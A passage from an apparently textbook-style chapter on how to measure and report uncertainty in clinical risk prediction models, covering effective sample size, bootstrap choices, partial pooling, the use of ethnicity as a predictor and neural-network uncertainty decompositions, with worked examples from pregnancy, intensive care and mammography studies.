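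The gap between the posterior mean and the ordinary prediction grows with the uncertainty. In the constructed cohort, the ordinary prediction is 5% for both women in their twenties and women in their forties. With separate age bands and a flat prior, the posterior mean would be about 5.0% for the younger women and 5.2% for the older women. Reporting the posterior mean would therefore slightly raise the older women's risk, because there is less data on them.

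Sadatsafavi and Riley also tested their intervals in simulations. Depending on the prior and the sample size, between 91.7% and 95.5% of the 95% intervals contained their target value. These figures are averages over all the simulated patients, so coverage could be worse for rare types of patient. In the simulations where the model had the wrong form, the target was the "pseudo-true" risk, which is the prediction that the wrong model would settle on with unlimited data. Intervals that cover this value well can still exclude the patient's actual risk.

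In their sample size framework, Riley and colleagues use "posterior distribution" for both the results of repeated sampling and Bayesian results. The two are nearly the same when the sample is large and the prior is weak, so the measures in this chapter work with either.

### The number of similar patients

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, express the uncertainty of a prediction as a number of patients. Imagine a doctor who ignored the model and found m patients with exactly the same predictor values as the new patient. The share of them who had the outcome would be an estimate of the risk, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The effective sample size is the m that makes this variance equal to the variance of the model's prediction:

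effective sample size = p(1 − p) / var(p̂)

For logistic regression, var(p̂) is approximately [p(1 − p)]² × var(logit p̂). The effective sample size is therefore 1 / [p(1 − p) × var(logit p̂)].

When the model estimates each age band of the constructed cohort separately, the variance of the log-odds for women in their forties is 1/(253 × 0.0475), where 0.0475 is p(1 − p). Their effective sample size is 253, the number of women in the band. With the straight line, their effective sample size is about 1,370, which is 10,000 divided by 7.3, the value of the bracket in the earlier formula.

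| Age | Effective sample size, bands estimated separately | Effective sample size, straight line in age |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 993 | 2,140 |
| 20–29 | 5,273 | 8,370 |
| 30–39 | 3,481 | 4,830 |
| 40–49 | 253 | 1,370 |

The effective sample size of 1,370 relies on the straight-line assumption. If the risk actually climbs faster after 40, the prediction will be too low, but the effective sample size will still be well over 1,000. Thomassen and colleagues' definition of effective sample size includes the condition "given that the model is correct".

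Thomassen and colleagues show the same trade-off with real patients. Among 1,214 people with heart attacks, only 28 were in shock when they reached hospital. In a logistic model with age and shock as predictors, these 28 patients had effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. Their effective sample sizes were much higher in a model with age alone, but that model left out shock, a strong predictor of death. Thomassen and colleagues doubt whether effective sample sizes from different models are comparable. At the least, a larger effective sample size is not a reason to prefer a model that leaves out an important predictor.

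The effective sample size can also exceed the number of patients in the data when the predicted risk is close to zero. This happened for some of the younger heart attack patients, whose effective sample sizes were above the total of 1,214. The model had extrapolated to a very low risk for these patients, which left little room for error if the model was right. For rare outcomes, even a large effective sample size can correspond to few events. Among 1,370 women, a 5% risk would mean about 68 complications, but the average US stillbirth rate would mean about two stillbirths.

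### Redrawing patients or redrawing outcomes

The definition of effective sample size applies to any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, but machine-learned models rarely have a formula for var(p̂). *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of estimating this variance. The ordinary bootstrap resamples patients together with their outcomes. The parametric bootstrap keeps every patient but draws new outcomes at random using the fitted model's risks, so a patient with a risk of 0.2 has the outcome in about a fifth of the new samples.

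To find out which was more accurate, the researchers fitted five types of model to data from 2,812 GUSTO-I patients, 900 of whom had died. They treated each fitted model as the truth, generated 100 new sets of outcomes from it, and refitted the model to each set. They used the variation among each patient's 100 predictions to calculate a nearly true effective sample size, which they compared with the bootstrap estimates.

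The ordinary bootstrap estimated effective sample sizes well for logistic regression and the elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients. Its estimates were somewhat too high for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, much too high for the random forest, and too low for the neural network. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate for all five models.

Thomassen and colleagues point out that the theory behind the ordinary bootstrap relies on conditions that many machine-learned models violate, especially those with discrete structures such as trees. The parametric bootstrap needs milder conditions. Thomassen and colleagues do not identify the mechanism behind the errors, but a plausible one for the random forest is that deep trees can fit the outcome of each patient in their data almost exactly. In the ordinary bootstrap, a patient who died is recorded as dead in every sample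 that includes them, so their predicted risk stays high and varies too little. The parametric bootstrap changes the patient's outcome from sample to sample, which shows how much the prediction depends on it.

The neural network may have had a different problem, because an ordinary bootstrap sample contains over a third fewer distinct patients than the original dataset, and training on less varied data could make a flexible model less stable.

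The test favoured the parametric bootstrap because the researchers generated the "true" variation the same way the bootstrap does, by keeping the patients fixed and drawing outcomes from a fitted model. The bootstrap's advantage might be smaller if the fitted model were badly wrong.

### Five models for the same patients

Thomassen and colleagues then used the parametric bootstrap on models built from all 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I, with the same 15 candidate predictors. In 17,796 patients from other countries, every model had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83, and the calibration slopes were all between 0.96 and 1.04. By the usual measures there was almost nothing to choose between them. The effective sample sizes were very different:

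| Model | Median | Minimum | Maximum | Standard error of a 7% risk at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 | 0.6 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 | 2,595 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 | 1.8 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 | 13 |

(The last column follows from the definition of effective sample size. About 7% of the GUSTO-I patients died.)

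In a sample of 23,034, the logistic regression's prediction for one patient was only as precise as an estimate from 12 similar people. With the elastic net, the median of this equivalent number of people was lower but the minimum was higher, so precision was more even across patients.

The random forest's median of 4 is alarmingly low, but it may not be typical of random forests. Thomassen and colleagues used the software's default settings to save computing time. When Riley and Collins limited the depth of the trees in their own random forest, its average MAPE fell from 0.047 to 0.019. Thomassen and colleagues also calculated the effective sample sizes for the patients whose data they had used to build the models. If a forest's prediction for a patient depends heavily on that patient's own outcome, it will vary a lot when the outcome changes. Predictions for new patients, whose outcomes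 are not in the data, could be more stable.

Effective sample size reflects only the variance of a prediction, so a larger one is not always better. A model that gave all 23,034 patients the average risk would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for each of them, but it would be useless for distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Developers therefore need to consider effective sample size together with calibration and discrimination.

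Neither type of bootstrap captures specification uncertainty. The five models often gave the same patient quite different risks, and rebuilding any one of them 200 times would not have shown these differences. Developers can include automatic steps, such as tuning by cross-validation, in each repetition. Thomassen and colleagues kept the tuned settings fixed in their simulations because repeating the tuning would have taken too long. A bootstrap also doesn't capture applicability uncertainty or correct for a development sample that doesn't represent the intended patients.

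Both types of bootstrap can be badly misleading for the smallest groups, because they can make the predictions based on the least evidence appear the most stable. A sample like the US stillbirth records would probably contain no stillbirths among women aged 50 or more, and redrawing the same women can never produce one. A model that estimates these women's risk separately would therefore put it at or near zero every time. The parametric bootstrap would draw new outcomes from that near-zero risk and get the same result.

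## How a model's assumptions can hide a group's uncertainty

A group with little data can still get narrow intervals. If developers leave out the variable that defines the group, its members get intervals based on the whole sample, whether or not the model predicts their risk accurately. Riley and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where they planned a model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

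### Kidney injury with and without ethnicity

The model estimates the risk of kidney injury within 48 hours from nine predictors: age, sex, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and five blood measurements. The researchers forecast its precision from the records of 20,413 patients at a Boston hospital, 72% of them White and 2% Asian. The usual criteria require a development sample of 511, which would include about 370 White patients and 13 Asian patients. Despite this imbalance, the 95% interval would have an average width of 0.17 in both groups.

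The researchers then added ethnicity to the model, which added five coefficients and raised the minimum sample size to 795. The table shows the precision they calculated for that sample size, with a risk threshold of 10%.

| Recorded ethnicity | Patients expected among 795 | Average interval width | Average misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 575 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Unknown | 87 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
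| Black | 62 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Hispanic | 28 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Other | 23 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Asian | 20 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

(The patient numbers follow from each group's share of the full dataset.)

White patients' intervals are narrower than before, by about as much as expected from the larger sample. Asian patients' intervals are twice as wide as before, because the model now estimates a coefficient from about 20 people. For a risk of 0.20 estimated from 20 patients alone, the variance formula gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.43, which is also 0.35 wide.

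Both models are based on little evidence about Asian patients. The first model gives them narrow intervals only because it assumes that ethnicity adds no information about risk once the nine other predictors are known. Under that assumption, an Asian patient and a White patient with the same nine values have the same risk, so the outcomes of hundreds of White patients also count as evidence about Asian patients. Leaving ethnicity out is equivalent to fixing its coefficients at zero, with no uncertainty.

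If the assumption is true, the narrow intervals are justified and the second model uses the data less efficiently. But suppose it is false. Among patients with the same values for the nine predictors, 98% are White and 2% are Asian, and the risk is 10% for the White patients and 16% for the Asian patients. A model without ethnicity would predict a risk of about 10.1% for all of them. That is the correct average, but it is much too low for the Asian patients, and a larger sample would narrow the interval around it without correcting the error.

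In this example, Riley and colleagues assumed that every other ethnic group had a higher risk than White patients, instead of estimating the effect of ethnicity. The figures therefore show how precision depends on the choice of model and are not evidence about who gets kidney injury. Riley and colleagues point out that the disparity would matter much less with all 20,413 patients, 508 of whom were Asian.

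### When the straight line is wrong

A model can include the right variable and still hide a group's uncertainty if it gives that variable the wrong form. In the constructed cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, every woman had a 5% risk of the complication, so it was correct to assume a straight line in age. Suppose instead that the risk is 9% for women in their forties and 5% for the other age bands.

The true risk for the 253 women in their forties is 0.09, so about 23 of them would have the complication. If the observed rates match the true risks, the straight-line model estimates their risk at 0.058, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.072, which excludes the true risk. If researchers repeated the study many times, only about 3% of their intervals would include the true risk.

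Because the line depends mostly on data from younger women, the data from women in their forties move the estimated risk for that group only about a quarter of the way from 5% to 9% on the log-odds scale. They also tilt the line slightly, so the estimated risk is 5.4% for women in their thirties and 4.6% for women under 20.

With a million pregnancies instead of 10,000, the interval for women in their forties would run from 0.056 to 0.059. The formula correctly measures sampling uncertainty, but the error comes from assuming a straight line, so a bootstrap that refits a straight line would not reveal it either.

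Researchers could look for the error by adding a separate term for women in their forties and testing whether it improves the fit. At the usual 5% significance level, this test would detect the error in about two-thirds of cohorts of this size, and far less often in smaller ones. Researchers could also check calibration by age group in new patients, which a later chapter covers.

The relationship between age and risk can change sharply at older ages. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) modelled pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks in 153,432 births in the north-western United States. The model fits a flexible curve for each predictor, and the curve for age climbs steeply after 44. A straight line would miss this climb. The flexible curve can follow it, but its estimate at 46 depends mainly on the few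 women of about that age, so the estimate is more uncertain.

### Borrowing from larger groups

Developers could build a separate model for each group or a single model for everyone. *Combining heterogeneous subgroups with graph-structured variable selection priors for Cox regression*, a 2020 paper on cancer cohorts, notes that separate models lose power when a cohort is small and that simple pooling can give biased results when cohorts differ. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses information from large groups to inform the estimates for small ones.

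A common version is the Bayesian hierarchical model. It treats the groups' log-odds as draws from a shared distribution, with a standard deviation τ that describes how much groups really differ. If a group's own data give an estimate with variance v, the partially pooled estimate is:

w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (typical value for all groups), where w = τ² / (τ² + v)

A small group has a large v, so its w is small and its estimate moves a long way towards the typical value. Setting τ to zero gives every group the same estimated risk, while a very large τ leaves each group with an estimate based almost entirely on its own data.

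The table shows the results of several approaches for women in their forties in the constructed cohort. Partial pooling here uses the 5% risk of the other age bands as the typical value and treats it as known. With τ = 0.1, 95% of groups would have odds within about 20% of the typical odds, and with τ = 0.3, within a factor of 1.8.

| Approach | Estimate if the true risk is 9% | 95% interval if the true risk is 9% | 95% interval if the true risk is 5% |
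|---|---|---|---|
| One risk for all ages | 0.051 | 0.047–0.056 | 0.046–0.054 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.047–0.066 | 0.042–0.060 |
| Straight line in age | 0.058 | 0.046–0.072 | 0.040–0.063 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.3 | 0.074 | 0.053–0.101 | 0.034–0.073 |
| Separate estimate | 0.090 | 0.060–0.132 | 0.029–0.085 |

When the true risk is 5%, every interval contains it and borrowing makes the interval narrower, but when the true risk is 9%, strong borrowing produces nearly the same error as ignoring age.

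Partial pooling has a smaller average squared error than the separate estimate when d² is less than v + 2τ², where d is the true gap between the group's log-odds and the typical value. In this cohort, giving women in their forties the same 5% risk as everyone else is better than relying on their own data if their true risk is between 5% and about 6.4%. Partial pooling with τ = 0.3 is better than relying on their own data up to a true risk of about 7.9%. If their true risk is 9%, partial pooling is worse, and its 95% interval would contain the true risk in only about four samples out of five.

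Researchers do not know d, and they usually have to estimate τ from the differences between groups, which is difficult with four age bands. Even ten groups may not be enough. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) reanalyses a trial of the drug imatinib in ten types of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. Response rates ranged from 0 out of 3 patients to 7 out of 29, and the paper criticises the standard hierarchical model for treating all ten types as one pool. Two other methods first sorted the types into clusters with high and low response, but one put four types in the high cluster and the other put two.

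However, a standard chi-squared test on these data gives a statistic of 4.4, whereas chance alone would give about 9 on average. The observed differences are no larger than we would expect if all ten types had the same response rate, so a single pool may be reasonable here. Groups this small provide little evidence about which other groups resemble them.

Penalties can serve the same purpose as a hierarchical model when there are thousands of predictors. In *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026) predicted death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of 66,885 hospital stays. They split each predictor's effect into a part common to all patients, a part for the broad category of illness and a part for the specific diagnosis group. A penalty shrinks these parts towards zero, so a diagnosis group gets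 its own effect only if the data support it strongly enough.

In simulations with 40 diagnosis groups, the best version of this method had the clearest advantage when each group had 30 or 50 patients. With 200 per group, all the penalised regressions performed similarly. In the hospital data, using a separate model for each category of illness ranked patients less well than the regressions that shared information between categories. In the final model, 14 of the 24 categories had no effects of their own.

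The 14 categories may still follow different rules. The data come from Medicare, the US insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and include only 37 stays for pregnancy and childbirth. With so few stays, the penalty could remove even a large difference for those patients. Jiang and colleagues evaluated ranking but not calibration, and they note that the method depends on the diagnosis hierarchy reflecting real clinical similarities.

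Good average results can also hide a worse estimate for an unusual group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which borrowing information substantially reduced the mean squared error across the subgroups of clinical trials. That average error could fall even if the estimate for the one subgroup that truly differs became less accurate.

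### Moving a model between Asia and Africa

Transfer learning trains a model on one population and then adjusts it for another. Wei, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2026) tested it on pregnancies in India, Pakistan, Kenya, Zambia and Ghana in *Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations*. They trained a neural network on women from one continent and applied it to women from the other, as if the second continent had a published equation but no available patient records.

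To imitate the published equation, they fitted a logistic regression to three-quarters of the women on the second continent. They used its coefficients to calculate a risk for each woman on the first continent and retrained part of the network to reproduce these risks. They used the remaining quarter for testing. The table gives the AUC for three of the six outcomes.

| Outcome and test population | Network before adjustment | Adjusted network | Local logistic regression | Network trained on local data |
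|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stillbirth, Africa | 0.738 | 0.879 | 0.831 | 0.961 |
| Neonatal death, Africa | 0.585 | 0.665 | 0.619 | 0.666 |
| Preterm birth, Africa | 0.682 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.702 |
| Stillbirth, Asia | 0.946 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Neonatal death, Asia | 0.693 | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.878 |
| Preterm birth, Asia | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.663 | 0.681 |

Adjustment improved the AUC for all six outcomes in both directions, and the adjusted network always did better than the local logistic regression. For the Asian women, though, its advantage over the regression was small, and the regression alone gave most of the improvement over the original network.

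Stillbirth in Africa is the main exception to the good results, because the adjusted network still performed much worse than the one trained on local outcomes. Wei and colleagues also tried adjusting the network with the African women's characteristics but not their outcomes, and the AUC reached only about 0.92. The African outcomes evidently contained information that was missing from both the Asian data and the logistic equation.

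Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. Researchers on both continents followed the same protocol and measured the same variables in the same way. The "published" equation also came from the same cohort as the test women, whereas a real published equation would probably come from a different population or an earlier period.

To imitate a less suitable equation, the researchers reversed 10% of the outcomes at random before fitting the logistic regression. The AUC for stillbirth in Africa fell only from 0.879 to 0.829, which they regard as a sign of robustness. But reversing 10% of outcomes would raise the apparent stillbirth rate from 2.7% to about 12%, so the network was learning from risks that were several times too high on average. Such an error barely affects the AUC. The study supports borrowing as a way to rank women, but it does not show whether the borrowed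 risks are correct, because it reports neither calibration nor uncertainty intervals.

### Should ethnicity be a predictor?

Most of the argument for including ethnicity in a model concerns accuracy for minorities. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues averaged over race in established US models of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer to produce versions that don't use race. These versions underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. Predicted risks for White people hardly changed. According to *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, this pattern should appear wherever most of the data come from White patients.

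Coots and colleagues assumed the original models were correct, so they could not have found that including race made the predictions worse. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) compared predictions with observed rates of diabetes and also found that a model without race underestimated minorities' risk.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that race is just another variable that can help predict illness, even if it doesn't cause the illness. On this view, leaving race out harms patients whenever including it would change which decision is best for them.

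One objection is that ethnic categories are too crude. According to *Ethnic disparities in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, the risk of these disorders is very high in Filipino women and low in East Asian women, yet official statistics count both as "Asian". A model that used this category would average their risks and be wrong for both groups. Genetic ancestry is not an obvious replacement. In *Genetically Estimated Ancestry and the Risk of Pre-Eclampsia*, Conti-Ramsden, Nicolaides and colleagues (2025) found that 11% of women who described themselves as Black, and about 5% of those who described themselves as White, had less than half the expected ancestry. West African ancestry was associated with pre-eclampsia, but adding it did not improve an established prediction model that already used self-reported ethnicity.

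Another objection is that a model's predictions can reproduce past inequality. A US calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean used to predict a 15% to 18% lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women than for White women. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that a 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed as well as the old one. But removing race may not remove all the bias. *Automating Racism* points out that the new calculator treats every earlier caesarean as medically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary ones.

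Including race can also make a model miss more patients in a minority group. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race left the overall AUC at 0.84, but the model identified only 43% of admitted Black patients, down from 54%. Admission depends partly on the decisions of hospital staff, so a model that predicts it accurately may reproduce differences in how staff treated patients.

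In March 2026, US heart guidelines switched to the PREVENT equations, which do not use race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the change and suggests that removing race made the science more accurate. The new equations also draw on data from 6 million people and add kidney health and postcode, so any gain in accuracy could come from those changes. The equations show that developers can replace race with more direct measures of health and living conditions, if they have the data.

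The errors in risk may affect decisions less than one would expect from their size. Coots and colleagues found that at least 95% of people would get the same recommendation whether or not the model included race, because few have a risk close to the threshold. Including race had a larger benefit when treatment was scarce and only the patients at highest risk could have it. Their calculation treats the coefficients for small groups as if they were known exactly, so it leaves out the drawback seen in the kidney injury example.

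Developers can reduce that drawback by including ethnicity with a penalty or a hierarchical prior, so that a small group's estimate departs from the common risk only as far as its data justify. Bosschieter and colleagues instead propose including race while building the model, then setting its contribution to zero before doctors use it. This prevents other predictors, such as body mass index, from absorbing the differences between racial groups. But women who differ only in race then get the same predicted risk again, and an interval calculated for that risk would omit the uncertainty about race's contribution, which was large enough in their data for some groups' error bars to overlap.

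## Too little data or unpredictable outcomes: evidence from medical machine learning

Recruiting more women over 40 is a good remedy when a model's predictions for them are uncertain because its development sample includes too few. But if their outcomes depend on something that nobody recorded, even thousands of extra patients with the same few predictors won't help much, and only better measurements could.

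### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the error in a group's predictions into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded predictors, so it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. To define bias and variance, they imagine developers building the same type of model repeatedly from new samples of the same size. Bias is error that arises because the models' average prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance is error that arises because individual models differ from that average, which is sampling uncertainty.

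For squared error, the three add up to the total. The table shows this for the constructed cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, again with a true risk of 9% for women in their forties and 5% for everyone else.

| Women and model | Noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties, bands estimated separately | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Forties, bands estimated separately | 0.0819 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Forties, straight line in age | 0.0819 | 0.0010 | 0.00004 |

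The total error is much larger for women in their forties, but nearly all of the difference is noise, which is greater for a risk of 9% than for a risk of 5% because 9% is closer to one half. Ten times as many pregnancies would cut the variance to a tenth and leave the other two columns unchanged. With separate bands, the variance is tiny even though the interval for women in their forties runs from 6% to 13%. Comparing total error between groups is therefore a poor way to find out how well a model estimates their risks.

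Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal error in both only if it is given new information or makes worse predictions than it could for some patients.

### The learning-curve test

To find out how much of a gap is due to scarce data, researchers can rebuild the model with more and more patients and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues assume that with enough patients the curve has the form:

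error = α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of patients from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. For women in their forties with separate bands, the error is 0.0819/n + 0.0819, so β is 1 and both α and δ are 0.0819.

If the gap between two groups closes as the sample grows, the cause was too little data. A gap that remains is due to noise or bias. To look for bias, researchers can try a more flexible model. Noise doesn't depend on the model, so any change in the remaining gap must come from bias.

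Chen and colleagues tried this on US census data, predicting who earns over $50,000. Their model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000. They estimate that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. They warn that δ is hard to estimate, because the first term dominates at practical sample sizes.

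In their medical example, Chen and colleagues predict death in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Larger groups did not always have lower error. Hispanic patients, 3.4% of the total, had the lowest error, below that of White patients, who made up 71%. The "Other" group, 14.8% of the total, had the highest. Hispanic and Black patients had very different errors, although their death rates were similar, at 10.3% and 10.9%. Some of the gaps narrowed with more data. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, and Chen and colleagues suggest collecting further variables or data from more patients where gaps are this large.

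A gap in error between groups can also persist in a very large sample. *Representational ethical model calibration* (Carruthers, Straw and colleagues, 2022) used 150,000 records from UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict a blood measure of long-term glucose levels. On a standardised scale, the error was 0.187 for men and 0.151 for women in new data, compared with 0.186 and 0.152 in the training data. High variance from scarce data would normally make the error clearly larger in new data, so it can't explain this gap. The gap more likely arose because more of the men had diabetes, which makes glucose levels more variable.

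Carruthers and colleagues then retrained the model with extra copies of records from the groups it predicted badly. These copies added no information about any patient. The error in those groups fell by 0.027 on average, but it rose by 0.081 in the others.

### How neural networks are made to show uncertainty

Learning curves describe whole groups. For individual patients, developers of neural networks usually compare several predictions for the same person.

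One way to get several predictions for the same patient is to train an ensemble, which consists of many copies of a neural network that differ only in the random choices made in training, such as the starting values. Developers can then see how much the copies' predictions vary. Using dropout instead takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step of training. Developers normally turn it off afterwards, but if they leave it on, each run gives a slightly different prediction. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses 100 runs per patient.

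Neither method is equivalent to a bootstrap. Every network in such an ensemble learns from the same patients, so the spread can omit much of the sampling uncertainty. With dropout, the spread also depends on the share of units switched off, which the developers choose.

A common next step is to divide the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts using entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with risk p, the entropy in bits is:

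H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the risk is one half. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard split:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric part = the average entropy of the separate predictions
- epistemic part = the total minus the aleatoric part

Suppose every network predicts a risk of 0.5 for a patient. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, because the predictions are identical. If half the networks predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each prediction now has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53 bits.

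### Is the split real?

Many researchers doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure what their names suggest. According to *Position* (2025), the two are about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be the epistemic estimate's role, and at predicting where human labellers disagree. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark on a standard set of photographs in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88. With a correlation that high, patients with a high value for one would usually have a high value for the other, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

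*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the epistemic part can shrink as networks get larger, even if the gaps in the training data remain. This problem matters more for small groups. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) raises the mathematical objection that the epistemic part is not largest under complete ignorance. It is only 0.28 bits if the networks' predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 1 bit if half the networks give 0 and half give 1. The paper favors a split based on variance.

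*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) defends the entropy split for models that meet a stricter condition than ordinary calibration. Among patients the model treats alike, the spread of risks it predicts must match the spread of their true risks. This condition would be hard to check in medicine, where the true risks are unknown.

### Uncertainty and group size in mammograms

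*Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) is an early test of whether smaller groups get more uncertain predictions. The researchers trained a network on about 108,000 mammograms from 33 clinical sites to sort breast density into four categories, and ran it 100 times per image with dropout on.

Predictions were not consistently more uncertain for smaller racial groups. The variance between runs was 0.0035 both for White patients, who made up 81% of the data, and for Asian patients, who made up 1.8%. It was 0.0043 for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.7%. Uncertainty was moderately related to the number of images from each type of scanner, but this relationship depended on how the researchers measured uncertainty.

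| Scanner | Share of data | Variance between runs | 1 minus the highest probability | Agreement with radiologists (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senograph | 55.8% | 0.0034 | 0.280 | 0.66 |
| Senoscan | 36.4% | 0.0037 | 0.304 | 0.64 |
| ADS | 5.4% | 0.0032 | 0.272 | 0.60 |
| Other | 2.5% | 0.0059 | 0.270 | 0.55 |

The predictions were worst for the rarest scanners. These predictions also had the highest variance between runs, but they looked the most certain on the simpler measure in the fourth column.

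Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) looked at age in a more recent study, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*. They applied dropout to a network that detects cancer in a public set of 54,706 mammograms, and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability.

| Age | Mammograms | Share with cancer | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
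| Under 40 | 476 | 1.1% | 0.009 |
| 40–49 | 10,048 | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| 50–59 | 18,664 | 1.5% | 0.012 |
| 60–69 | 18,003 | 2.3% | 0.014 |
| 70–79 | 6,348 | 4.8% | 0.020 |
| 80 and over | 1,167 | 5.0% | 0.026 |

The smallest group had the lowest uncertainty, so uncertainty did not follow group size here either. It roughly followed how common cancer was, probably for the same reason that intervals in logistic regression widen as the risk approaches one half. Uncertainty differed threefold between the youngest and oldest women in this dataset, although Kundu and colleagues describe the variation between subgroups as nominal. In the other dataset they studied, of 217,672 mammograms, all subgroups had values between 0.05 and 0.08.

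The 476 mammograms from women under 40 include only five with cancer, so the low figure for this group does not show that the network is reliable for them. Uncertainty about a model's *accuracy* does depend heavily on group size. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of heart ultrasound, the 95% interval for accuracy spans 21 percentage points for White patients and 67 to 100 points for the other racial groups.

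### Hospital records and missing measurements

In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 networks to predict death in hospital from intensive care records. The networks had almost identical AUCs (mean 0.86, standard deviation 0.003), but their predictions for a single patient could differ by up to 57.5 percentage points.

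The researchers compared uncertainty across 773 newborns and four adult age groups of 1,216 patients each. Uncertainty rose steadily with age, as did mortality. Group size can't explain the rise among adults, because the four groups were equally large. Uncertainty was also slightly higher for the 2,548 women than for the 3,089 men, but so was mortality, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the difference came from having less data on women or from their outcomes being harder to predict.

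Scarce data did matter at the level of individual words. In a version of the model that gives each word in the clinical notes its own uncertainty, rare words were generally more uncertain than common ones. Random choices in training also affected groups differently. Networks that ranked women by risk more accurately tended to rank men less accurately, with a correlation of −0.44.

Missing measurements can make predictions for a group more uncertain even when the group is as large as the others. Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, simulated 1,000 patients, half from rural clinics and half from major hospitals. They left out scans for 45% of the rural patients and 10% of the hospital patients. The network's predictions were 15.3% more uncertain for the rural patients, but slightly more accurate (85.5% against 82.6%).

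Anthonio and colleagues interpret the higher uncertainty as a sign that the training data represent rural patients poorly. But in their simulation the obvious cause is the missing scans, and adding more rural patients without scans would not supply them. The simulation illustrates how missing scans can raise uncertainty, but it is not evidence about real clinics.

### Cancer tissue images

Several recent studies of medical images use conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible answers. Developers use a separate calibration sample to make the sets just large enough to contain the correct answer for a chosen share of patients, often 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty but doesn't show where it comes from.

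In *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions*, Dey, Banerji and colleagues (2025) used the method to predict tumour grade and survival from tissue images. Uncertainty about survival fell with age in both glioma (a brain cancer) and kidney cancer. Uncertainty about grade was higher for men in both cancers, while uncertainty about survival was higher for women with glioma and for men with kidney cancer. The two sex differences in glioma come from the same patients, so group size can't explain both.

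The test sets included only 75 glioma patients and 46 kidney patients, so these differences could be due to chance. Some groups also missed the 90% target, which Dey and colleagues attribute to small calibration samples. Follow-up may explain part of the age pattern, because uncertainty was higher for patients who were still alive and whose full survival time was unknown.

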